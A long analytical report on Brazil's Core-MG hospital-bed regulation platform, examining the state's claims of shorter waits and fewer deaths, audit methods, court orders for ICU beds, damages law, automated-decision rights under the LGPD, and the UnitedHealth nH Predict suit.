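At any given moment, then, about as many requests were waiting as before. If the additional 2,000 a day were as difficult as the others, the centre was getting through 80% more work without a longer queue, which would be a real achievement. But suppose that they were duplicates or simple cases that staff cleared almost immediately. The other 2,500 would then account for all the waiting, and their average would be

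4,500 × 90 ÷ 2,500 = 162 minutes,

or 2 hours 42 minutes. That is three minutes less than under SUSfácil. Without a breakdown by type of request, the state's figures fit a large improvement for ordinary patients or almost none.

An average over all requests is also a poor guide to waits for intensive care, which accounted for about 6% of requests in 2023. In a hypothetical case where the new platform raised the average wait for ICU requests from 8 hours to 12 and cut it for all other requests from 2 hours 25 minutes to 50 minutes, the overall average would still fall from 2 hours 45 minutes to 1 hour 30 minutes. The department has not published a separate figure for ICU patients.

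### The 36% fall in deaths

The 36% comes from comparing Core-MG's first month with the equivalent period of 2025, when SUSfácil was still in use. The department did not publish the number of deaths in either period or say which deaths it had counted. The figure almost certainly does not cover all deaths in Minas Gerais, since most people who die there do not have an open bed request. The table shows three narrower counts and how each could fall without any lives being saved.

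| Deaths counted | Would Molina be included? | How the count could fall anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Patients still waiting for a bed | No, she died after reaching an ICU | Faster transfers move some deaths to the receiving hospital |
| Everyone with a request, including after admission | Yes | Patients who travel outside the platform drop out of the count |
| Requests that staff closed with "death" as the reason | Unclear | Staff choose another reason, or close the request late |

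If the department counted only deaths in the queue, its figure leaves out the death that made Core-MG known abroad.

The switch could have affected the count. Some patients were already waiting on 19 May, and their records had to move from one platform to the other. If a patient died that week and the hospital recorded the death in SUSfácil, or didn't record it at all, Core-MG's total would be too low. Such gaps should matter less as the weeks pass, so a count for July or August, which the department has not published, would be more reliable than one for the first month.

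The size of the fall is another reason for caution. If requests had risen by 80% and deaths had fallen by 36%, deaths per request would have fallen by 64% (0.64 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 0.36). A new way of requesting beds is unlikely to have prevented nearly two-thirds of deaths in its first month, because many people who need an urgent bed are too ill for an earlier transfer to save them. The number is easier to explain if the two platforms counted different groups of patients.

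Some of the fall may still be real, but it may not all be due to the software. Comparing the same weeks of the year accounts for the usual seasonal pattern, but not for a worse outbreak of respiratory infections in one of the two years. The public ambulance service, Samu, reached the last municipalities in the state in December 2025, between the two periods, according to Agência Minas. The state's plan for the new system also included more regulating doctors, who could have reduced deaths with almost any platform if they were working by May.

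The role of chance is harder to judge without the raw numbers. A 36% fall could easily be luck if deaths went from 25 to 16, but could not be if they went from 2,500 to 1,600.

### Patients who arrived by another route

Juiz de Fora's suit of 9 June contains the strongest reason to think that Core-MG's records are incomplete. Jonathan Ferreira Tomaz, the city's health secretary, said that more than 700 people from other municipalities had recently reached the city through a "parallel" regulation, outside the normal route. If they came over the three weeks since the launch, that is about 33 a day. At the volume of the first days, the whole Southeast region, which has 8% of the state's population, would be expected to make about 240 requests a day. The city is a party to the dispute, and it did not say how many people used to arrive this way, so the figure of 700 does not measure the increase.

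These arrivals could make the state's results look better than they are. A town that gives up on the platform and drives a patient to Juiz de Fora removes a difficult case from the queue. If the patient dies in an emergency department there, Core-MG may have no record of the death.

The city also complained that the state was sending local patients too far away. This could happen even while patients from outside overcrowd the city's hospitals, if the centre in Belo Horizonte looks for beds across the state and nearby towns keep using the hospitals they know. Tomaz added that the city's health service was facing many court cases.

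The city also blamed the transfer of data from SUSfácil. It asked the court to order the state to restore normal patient flows immediately and investigate how the change had affected care and costs. Marcus Motta, the city's attorney general, said the case had to go to a court in Belo Horizonte because the platform affects the whole state.

The state's legal office told the news site Acessa.com that it does not comment on pending cases and would respond in court if summoned. According to *Sistema SUSFácil gera embate entre Prefeitura de Juiz de Fora e Estado*, the state did not answer questions about the data transfer, instability in the platform or the effects on the region. It is unclear whether the court has ruled on any of the city's requests.

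The death of the woman from Mar de Espanha became part of the same local dispute. Zanella reported it alongside the suit on 10 June. A week later the city council approved a request for a public hearing on Core-MG. In the request, published by Câmara Municipal de Juiz de Fora (2026), councillor Carlos Alberto de Mello cited news reports that associated her death with failures in the new system. He wrote that in practice the system was causing more disruption than it solved. The request contains no evidence of its own about her case and no reply from the state.

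Her family was looking for a neurological ICU bed, which fewer hospitals can offer than a general one. To connect her death with Core-MG, an investigator would need the same records as in Molina's case. Two deaths within weeks of a launch are a good reason to look for a fault. But with some 200 ICU requests a day across the state, some very sick patients will die whatever platform is used. Individual cases cannot show whether more of them died after 19 May, which would require comparing death rates before and after that date.

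The council took up the matter in early July. Magella (2026), in *Câmara Municipal faz audiência pública para discutir distribuição de vagas hospitalares*, described the concern that the state's central office could disrupt the distribution of hospital places.

### The assembly hearing of 1 July

The state assembly's human rights committee had called its own hearing for 1 July. *Audiência debate impactos do novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas* (2026), published before the hearing, lists the complaints, including hospital vacancies that disappeared from the system and poor integration with other software. It attributes the R$23 million estimate for the software to the request for the hearing.

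The most important complaint for judging the state's results came from the public prosecutors, who said they could not see certain indicators, including the number of patients who had died while waiting for a hospital place. Twelve days earlier, the department had announced a 36% fall in deaths. Either it had a count of deaths in the queue that the prosecutors could not see, or the 36% referred to other deaths. *Novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas é alvo de críticas* includes replies from Poliana Lopes, the deputy health secretary, on several points, but not on this one.

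Josely Ramos Pontes, the prosecutor who had warned of inconsistent information about hospitals' services, also said that people without identity documents were hard to register. Lopes replied that the system accepts them and that she would look into the reports. The platform exchanges data with the national registers of SUS users and health facilities. The department had presented this as a way to reduce errors, but it can also spread them. If the register of facilities is out of date, for example, Core-MG may send a patient to a hospital that no longer offers the service they need.

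Airton Carlos da Silva, the regulating doctor from Belo Horizonte, said that patients had already been transferred to hospitals without the facilities to treat them. He also said that the state's and city's systems did not work well together and that doctors had received too little training. The department had written on 2 June that it was providing training and manuals, and that any large launch needs continuing adjustments. Both accounts may be accurate, since the training may have been too short or come too late. Silva used to coordinate SUSfácil, so he knows the work well but may also prefer that platform.

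The State Health Council complained that the department had not launched the platform gradually. In its wider defence, the department said care had improved in recent years. Lopes pointed to a 30% increase in ICU beds, 1.1 million planned operations, more money for urgent-care units and the expansion of the ambulance service. None of this shows that Core-MG works, and the additional beds make it harder to credit the platform with shorter waits or fewer deaths, because more beds would shorten waits by themselves.

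### From July to December

On the afternoon of the hearing, Guimarães met mayors, municipal health secretaries and hospital representatives in Passos, in the southwest of the state. The local association of municipalities had called the meeting because of complaints about Core-MG. Folha da Manhã reported that the mayors gave the state a formal letter with their demands. Slow release of beds had been one of the main complaints in the newspaper's coverage the day before.

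Three weeks later, Maurício Silva, the mayor of Passos, told Folha da Manhã that under SUSfácil practically every patient went to the Santa Casa, the city's main hospital. He said Core-MG could send milder cases to other hospitals in the region and keep the Santa Casa for the more serious ones. Meanwhile, the city's urgent-care unit had more patients waiting for transfer.

The policy he described is reasonable, because a large hospital full of mild cases has no room for someone like Molina. It helps seriously ill patients find a bed, but patients with milder illnesses wait longer or travel further, and they are the ones mayors hear from. Complaints about distance may therefore result partly from the policy working as intended. Complaints that the most serious patients are still waiting are more worrying, because the policy is meant to help those patients.

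Those complaints had not gone away by 25 August, when Folha da Manhã published a survey of the governments of Passos and three other municipalities in the area. The governments reported improvement, mainly in communication with the state centre, but also long waits for seriously ill patients, orthopaedic cases and complex treatment. They also mentioned crowded hospitals, which changes to the platform cannot fix alone. Orthopaedics accounted for 102,396 requests in 2024, the second-largest group after general medical and paediatric care, with 541,339. If general medical requests were handled much faster, the average waiting time could improve even while every group on the municipalities' list still faced long waits.

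The survey covers four of the state's 853 municipalities, all far from São João Nepomuceno, and reports officials' impressions. It is still useful because it comes from critics who pressed the state for changes and then acknowledged progress. It also separates how quickly a centre answers hospitals from whether it has a bed to offer, which the state's averages combine.

By November, a new cause of delay had appeared in the Southeast region. *Com dívida de R$ 43,4 milhões e crise nos hospitais do SUS* (Lima, 2026) reports that prosecutors sued Juiz de Fora on 23 November to make it pay the R$43.4 million it owed private hospitals that treat SUS patients. Stoppages had already affected patients in a system that serves 94 municipalities. The city had earlier accused the state of disrupting regional care. Lima's article does not connect the unpaid bills with Molina's wait in June, but anyone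 measuring delays in the region over the whole of 2026 would have to separate the effects of the stoppages from those of Core-MG.

Lopes promised at the July hearing to check the prosecutors' reports, and the department said it would adjust the system where necessary. The department has not published a list of changes to the platform since then, so it is unclear whether the improvement around Passos came from new software, more staff or practice. The health workers' union had asked for an audit of the spending, but no such audit was public by early December, nor was any audit of how the platform ranks patients.

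### What an independent test would examine

A 2021 audit in Brazil examined Laura, an early-warning system that monitors patients already in hospital and alerts staff when one seems likely to deteriorate. The audit is old and covered a different product from Core-MG, so it is useful only as a precedent for auditing hospital software.

An auditor can check a warning system like Laura by comparing its alerts with what happened to patients. This shows how many of the patients who deteriorated had set off an alert in time, and how many alerts were false alarms. Repeating the comparison separately for men and women, for age groups and for each hospital can reveal a system that works well on average but misses certain patients.

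Core-MG needs those checks and others, because a score that is too high can take a bed from a sicker patient, whereas a false alarm from Laura wastes a nurse's time. An auditor would have to compare patients who were waiting at the same time. One way is to give experienced doctors the records of pairs of these patients, without the scores, and ask which patient in each pair needed the bed more. If the doctors usually agree with one another but not with the platform, the ranking is probably at fault. The auditor would also need to check results from small hospitals separately, since those hospitals have fewer tests available and may send less complete data.

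To find out whether the platform has saved lives, the auditor should start with everyone for whom a hospital requested a bed and count deaths from any cause, in any place, within, say, 30 days. Matching the requests to death certificates would include people who died after a transfer, as Molina did. The auditor would have to use hospitals' own admission records to identify patients who never entered the platform, like many of Juiz de Fora's 700.

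Every region switched to Core-MG on 19 May, which makes its effect on death rates harder to measure because an auditor can only compare them with earlier rates. The auditor would need weekly figures from well before the switch, to see whether death rates were already falling, and would have to allow for new beds, staff and ambulances. If the state had started in a few regions, as the State Health Council advised, an auditor could have compared them with regions still using SUSfácil in the same weeks, when a bad flu season would have affected both.

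There should be enough data to detect even a small change in deaths. Suppose that 30% of patients with an ICU request die within 30 days and that the platform reduces this to 28%. A simple comparison would need about 8,100 patients from before the switch and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At the 2023 rate of 217 ICU requests a day, hospitals in Minas Gerais make about 8,100 requests in a little over five weeks.

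## What the courts can do about a late bed and a death

While a patient is waiting for an intensive care bed, a Brazilian judge can order the government to provide one. If the patient dies, the relatives can claim damages. Molina's family sought such an order, but no published account documents a claim for damages.

### The family's legal actions

Gizmodo mentions only the family's request for a faster transfer. IBTimes UK also writes that the family "is suing" over the death, but its article names no court, defendant or claim for damages, and the only legal step it describes is the transfer request. The outlet may have mistaken that request for a suit over the death. As of early December 2026, no news report had described a later filing.

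A suit may still exist, because a judge can seal a file that contains medical details. The family also has until June 2031 to sue a public body, because such claims expire after five years in Brazil.

The result of the urgent request could matter a great deal in a later suit. If a judge ordered a transfer and the state missed the deadline, the family could point to a breach that does not depend on anybody's score. If the judge refused, the state would argue that a court had looked at the evidence in time and found it too weak. An order granted on 5 or 6 June might also explain why Molina got the bed in Oliveira, whatever her place in the queue. The timing was awkward for the family because 4 June was the Corpus Christi holiday and 6 June was a Saturday, days when Brazilian courts normally leave urgent requests to a duty judge.

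A request for a transfer loses its purpose when the patient dies. Damages need a claim of their own.

### Urgent orders for a bed

A judge can issue a provisional urgent order before a full hearing, and may do so without first hearing from the government. The patient or a relative can request the order through a lawyer or, if they cannot afford a lawyer, through the public defender's office. A public prosecutor can also request it on the patient's behalf. The Code of Civil Procedure requires evidence that the claimant is probably in the right and that waiting would cause harm. A doctor's report is often enough to show both when a patient's organs are failing and the hospital has no ICU.

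CIJMG, the state court system's research centre, advised judges in June 2023 to seek more information before deciding, when time allows. It recommends that they see a reasoned medical report or proof that the hospital has registered the patient in SUSfácil, and that they hear from the regulation centre. Checking for registration is useful because a centre cannot look for a bed that no hospital has requested. CIJMG also advises judges to consider how many other patients need the same beds and whether this patient is in the right place on the list. It wanted judges to have a dedicated channel for getting such information from the health authorities.

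Furtado disputes Molina's position on the list, but a judge is poorly equipped to decide whether it was right. CIJMG acknowledges that managing ICU beds takes specialist knowledge that judges do not have. A judge who hears an urgent request usually has a report about one patient and nothing comparable about the others. Such a report could show that Molina was gravely ill, but not that she was more ill than the patient with a score of 6.9.

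A narrower order might have suited this dispute better. A judge could order the regulation centre to have a doctor re-examine the score within a few hours, speak to the treating doctor and record the reasons for the decision. That could correct a wrong score without the judge having to rank patients. It would not help a correctly scored patient who was waiting because no suitable bed was free. The published accounts do not describe the kind of order Molina's family asked for.

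The order also has to reach the right authority. CIJMG explains that in Minas Gerais the state regulates emergency admissions and municipalities regulate planned ones. It says judges should direct their orders mainly to whichever government runs the service. For Molina's bed, that government was the state.

### What an order does to the queue

A judge can change who gets the next bed but cannot create one. Suppose eight patients are waiting, one suitable bed opens every eight hours, and a judge moves the eighth patient to the front. That patient gets a bed 7 × 8 = 56 hours sooner. Each of the other seven waits 8 hours longer, or 56 hours combined, so the total waiting time stays the same.

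The order may still save a life. If the eighth patient was in septic shock and the platform had ranked them too low, it is right to move them ahead of the seven others. If the ranking was right, the order helps a less urgent patient at the expense of the seven, none of whom is represented in court. CIJMG recognises this conflict and tells judges to weigh the claimant's right to health against other people's rights.

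A court order can add capacity in one way, because the state's 2022 rules let the regulation centre buy a private bed when a court requires it. That bed need not be taken from anyone in the public queue. An order can also speed up a transfer that is waiting for an ambulance or a signature. Urgent orders therefore do the least harm when they make the state use powers it already has, and the most when they only move a patient up the list.

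The best figures on these requests come from the Federal District, the area around Brazil's capital, Brasília. Researchers there reviewed the records of 883 adults in public hospitals and emergency units who went to court in 2017 and 2018 for an ICU bed with dialysis. Doctors had given each patient a priority level, from I, for those most likely to benefit from immediate intensive care, to IV, for those who were either dying or too well to need an ICU.

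| Priority level | Patients who went to court | Never admitted to such an ICU | Died in hospital after admission | Died in hospital without admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 255 | 101 (40%) | 53% | 98% |
| II | 178 | 69 (39%) | 45% | 75% |
| III | 394 | 195 (49%) | 69% | 88% |
| IV | 56 | 42 (75%) | 43% | 33% |

Going to court did not guarantee a bed. Of the 883 patients, 407 (46%) never got one. Of the 476 who were admitted, 213 were at priority level III or IV, meaning they had less to gain from intensive care, while 170 patients at levels I and II went without. The patients were not all waiting at the same time, so not all of those 213 beds could have gone to someone with higher priority. Lawsuits still appear to have diverted beds from the patients who needed them most.

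After adjustment for age, priority level and the reason for admission, patients who did not get a bed had 3.3 times the odds of dying, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4 to 4.6. This probably overstates the benefit of the beds. A patient who died an hour after the request counts as "never admitted", so that group includes many early deaths whether or not intensive care could have prevented them. The researchers also had no data on how long each patient waited for dialysis, and they excluded 22 people who were transferred to private ICUs. They did not follow patients who stayed in the queue without suing, who may have waited longer because of the others' court orders.

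Court orders have also failed in Minas Gerais, both before and after the change of platform. *Mulher morre esperando leito em UPA de JF e TJMG determina indenização* (2026) describes a woman with acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-moving blood cancer, who entered an urgent-care unit in Juiz de Fora in October 2022. The unit could not treat her, and on 30 October a judge gave the state and the city 24 hours to get her into a hospital. She died in the unit on 6 November. Pena (2026), in *Família denuncia demora na transferência de mulher entubada em BH*, reports a similar complaint from August 2026, when the family of an intubated woman in Belo Horizonte was still trying to get her transferred after a court decision.

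### Suing the state for damages

The leukaemia patient's four children sued, and the trial judge ordered Minas Gerais and Juiz de Fora to pay them R$50,000 each. In October 2026 the state's appeal court confirmed that the state and the city must pay, but reduced the amount to R$35,000 each to match its awards in similar cases. The state and the city can still appeal.

The claim by Molina's relatives rests on Article 37, paragraph 6, of the Brazilian Constitution. It makes public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, liable for harm their agents cause to others. The claimant must prove the harm and its cause, but not that anyone was at fault. The relatives would therefore not need to identify the doctor or programmer who made the mistake. If an official was negligent, the state can later recover the compensation from that person.

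When the complaint is that the state failed to act, many Brazilian judges require proof of fault, meaning that the public service did not work, worked badly or came too late. But in a 2016 case about a prisoner's death, the Supreme Federal Court held that the state is liable without proof of fault if it breaches a specific duty to protect someone, unless it could not have prevented the death.

How a court describes the events would therefore matter. If Molina died because the state did not find her a bed, that is an omission. But if Core-MG gave her too low a score and so the centre sent other patients ahead of her, her lawyers could call the ranking an act of the state, for which they would not have to prove fault. The state would answer that the platform only organised a shortage that already existed. It is unclear which description a judge would accept.

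Even if a judge required proof of fault, the family could rely on the state's own rules, which require the centre to keep working on a request until the patient has a suitable place. A day's gap in the log, or a failure to look for a private bed once she was close to death, would be strong evidence that the service had failed. The complaints at the July hearing would help less. They suggest that the platform had faults, but most of them became public after she died and do not show that the state knew of a danger in early June.

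A lack of beds is not a complete defence. In the leukaemia case, the state and the city blamed bureaucratic obstacles in the SUS and a shortage of beds and specialists. According to *Mulher morre esperando leito em UPA de JF e TJMG determina indenização*, the reporting judge, Maurício Soares, rejected this argument and held that management problems, full hospitals and the division of work between city and state do not cancel a person's right to medical help. The State Health Department has explained Molina's wait with a version of the same argument, that a transfer depends on a suitable vacancy.

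But Molina's case differs because she did reach an ICU and may have had no court order, while the leukaemia patient had an order with a 24-hour deadline and never reached a suitable hospital. The decision also does not bind judges in other cases.

*Mulher espera quase um mês por transferência para colocar marcapasso*, published by Tribuna de Minas in September 2026, reports that a woman's condition worsened and she died after waiting almost a month to move to a hospital that could fit a pacemaker. The court considered the lack of adequate treatment decisive in her decline and death, and awarded her widower R$100,000. A pacemaker is a specific treatment for a known fault in the heart's rhythm, so it was comparatively easy to say how the delay had harmed her. Molina's wait was much shorter, and doctors were reportedly still unsure what had made her ill.

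In October 2026, Tribuna de Minas' *Criança de 11 anos esperava há mais de um ano por especialistas* reported that a child had lost a place on a waiting list when a municipality switched booking platforms. A court also held the public authority responsible in that case, finding that it had failed in its duty, and ordered appointments with a child psychiatrist and a paediatric neurologist within 30 days. The stakes were lower than in Molina's case, and the court did not order damages. The ruling is still a useful precedent for anyone harmed by a faulty switch, although Molina's own request began on Core-MG.

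### Proving the cause

A family that proves a serious failure can still lose if the patient would have died anyway. Without Molina's hospital file, the medical evidence on delay cannot show whether she would have. A judge would normally appoint a medical expert to read the file and answer questions from both sides.

When the expert cannot be sure, Brazilian law allows the claimant to seek compensation for the loss of a chance instead of the final harm. The chance must have been real and serious, and the award must be smaller than it would be for the harm itself.

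The best-known Brazilian example comes from a television quiz. A contestant who had won R$500,000 could double it by answering one more question, but none of the four answers was correct. She declined to answer and later sued. In 2005 the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for most non-constitutional disputes, awarded her R$125,000, a quarter of the extra prize, because a fair question with four options would have given her at least a one-in-four chance.

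The same court applied the theory to medicine in 2012, in a case about a cancer patient whose doctor had made mistakes in her treatment. Critics raise a serious objection. The quiz contestant never gave an answer, so nobody can know what it would have been, whereas a patient's death has happened and the doubt is about what caused it. They say that a partial award then lets courts make up for weak proof by reducing the damages, and makes defendants pay for deaths they may not have caused. The court replied that the chance of survival has a value of its own, and that a patient can be deprived of it even if nobody can say how the illness would have ended.

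If a court would award R$100,000 for Molina's death itself, the figures invented earlier (a 70% chance of an earlier bed and a benefit of 40 percentage points) would give an award for the lost chance of

0.70 × 0.40 × R$100,000 = R$28,000.

This sum would rise to R$40,000 if the bed records showed that a suitable bed had gone to a less urgent patient two days earlier, because the 70% would become 100%. If the records showed that no suitable bed had become free, the claim about the score would be worth nothing, though the family could still argue that the state should have paid for a private bed. Judges rarely calculate so exactly. They tend to choose a sum for the death and reduce it by a proportion that seems fair.

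### Getting the records

An algorithm can make a case harder to prove, because the family cannot question it as they could a doctor. But it can also leave better evidence than a telephone call between two hospitals. Even under SUSfácil, the patient's file included a log of bed searches and reservations, according to SES-MG's manual.

Relatives can start by asking the hospital for the patient's records. Since 2014 the Federal Council of Medicine has advised doctors and hospitals to release a dead patient's records to the surviving spouse or legal heirs on request. The state may refuse to hand over the parts of the regulation centre's log that describe other patients, but those parts would show who went ahead of Molina. A court could order a copy without names, or let only the expert see the full list.

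The Code of Civil Procedure lets the family ask a judge to secure evidence before suing, including when the evidence might show whether a suit is worth bringing. In the suit itself, a judge can shift the burden of proof to the party that can more easily produce the facts. The state has the formula, the scores and the log, so the family would have a good argument that the state should have to prove the ranking was correct.

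A family would probably need the court's help to get a detailed log. At the July hearing, even public prosecutors complained that they had trouble obtaining Core-MG's totals.

### The right to have an automated decision reviewed

Article 20 of Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, seems to fit this dispute. It allows a person to request a review of any decision that affects their interests and rests solely on automated processing of their data. The organisation that made the decision must also explain its criteria and procedures if asked. The article does not mention AI, so it applies to a simple points table as much as to a machine-learning model.

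The word "solely" in Article 20 is the main obstacle. If regulating doctors assess each case, as Agência Minas reports, a doctor made the decision and the article does not apply. If the doctor just confirmed the number on the screen, the family could argue that the software had in effect made the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted a similar argument in December 2023, ruling that a German company's credit score could itself count as an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily when refusing loans. That ruling does not bind Brazilian judges, but the European rule, like Article 20, uses the word "solely".

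The state's best defence to a data protection claim under Article 20 is that a doctor reviewed Molina's request and judged her priority to be right. But the state would then be taking responsibility for a medical judgement, and would have to produce the doctor's reasons and defend them in court. It may be liable under the Constitution whether or not it uses this defence.

Article 20 also does not guarantee that a human will do the review. The original law did, but the government removed the requirement, and in 2019 the president vetoed Congress's attempt to restore a version of it. An organisation can withhold details that are trade secrets, in which case the national data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. The article sets no deadline for a review, although a patient in septic shock may die within hours.

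Molina's relatives may be unable to use the LGPD's right to a review. In 2023 the data protection authority concluded that the law does not cover the data of people who have died. On that reading, the right ended when Molina died, and her family would have to rely on the ordinary rules of evidence.

### Brazil's AI bill

Brazil has been working on a general AI law since before Core-MG existed. The Senate passed Bill 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee took it up. It was still there at the end of 2025. Under the Senate's text, most of the rules would take effect two years after the bill became law, so they could not have applied in June 2026 even if the Chamber had approved the bill at once.

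The Senate's version would have helped someone in Molina's position. It classes systems that set priorities in emergency services, including medical assistance, as high-risk. People affected by such systems would have the right to receive an explanation, contest the result and have a human review it. Public bodies would have to assess a high-risk system's likely effects on people's rights. For Core-MG, that could have meant publishing, before the launch, at least some information about how it ranks patients.

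The bill's protection would apply only if Core-MG counts as AI. Officials had used that term mainly for the bed search, so the state might argue that the priority score, which is the part of the platform the family blames, is an ordinary formula that the bill does not cover. Article 20 does not depend on whether the platform is AI, and neither does Juiz de Fora's action against the state, described in *Sistema SUSFácil gera embate entre Prefeitura de Juiz de Fora e Estado*.

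### The suit against UnitedHealth

The closest American case is a proposed class action against UnitedHealth, the country's largest health insurer. The estates of two patients filed it in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. It concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. The claimants say the company used these estimates to stop paying for care against doctors' advice, and that more than 90% of the refusals patients appealed were reversed. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

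Few patients appeal, and those who do may have the strongest cases, so the 90% figure does not mean that the tool is wrong nine times out of ten.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim allowed two claims to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty to carry out a contract in good faith. He dismissed the others because federal law on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, overrides them. The contract claims survived because the insurer had stated in its documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The judge did not decide whether the company had broken that promise.

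Molina's family would have no contract to rely on, but a Brazilian judge would face much the same factual question, since the state has also told the public that doctors review every case. The American claim is simpler in one respect, because a court can order an insurer to pay for nursing home care it wrongly refused to cover, and no other patient loses a bed as a direct result. A court that found Molina's score was too low would also have to ask which patient should have waited in her place.
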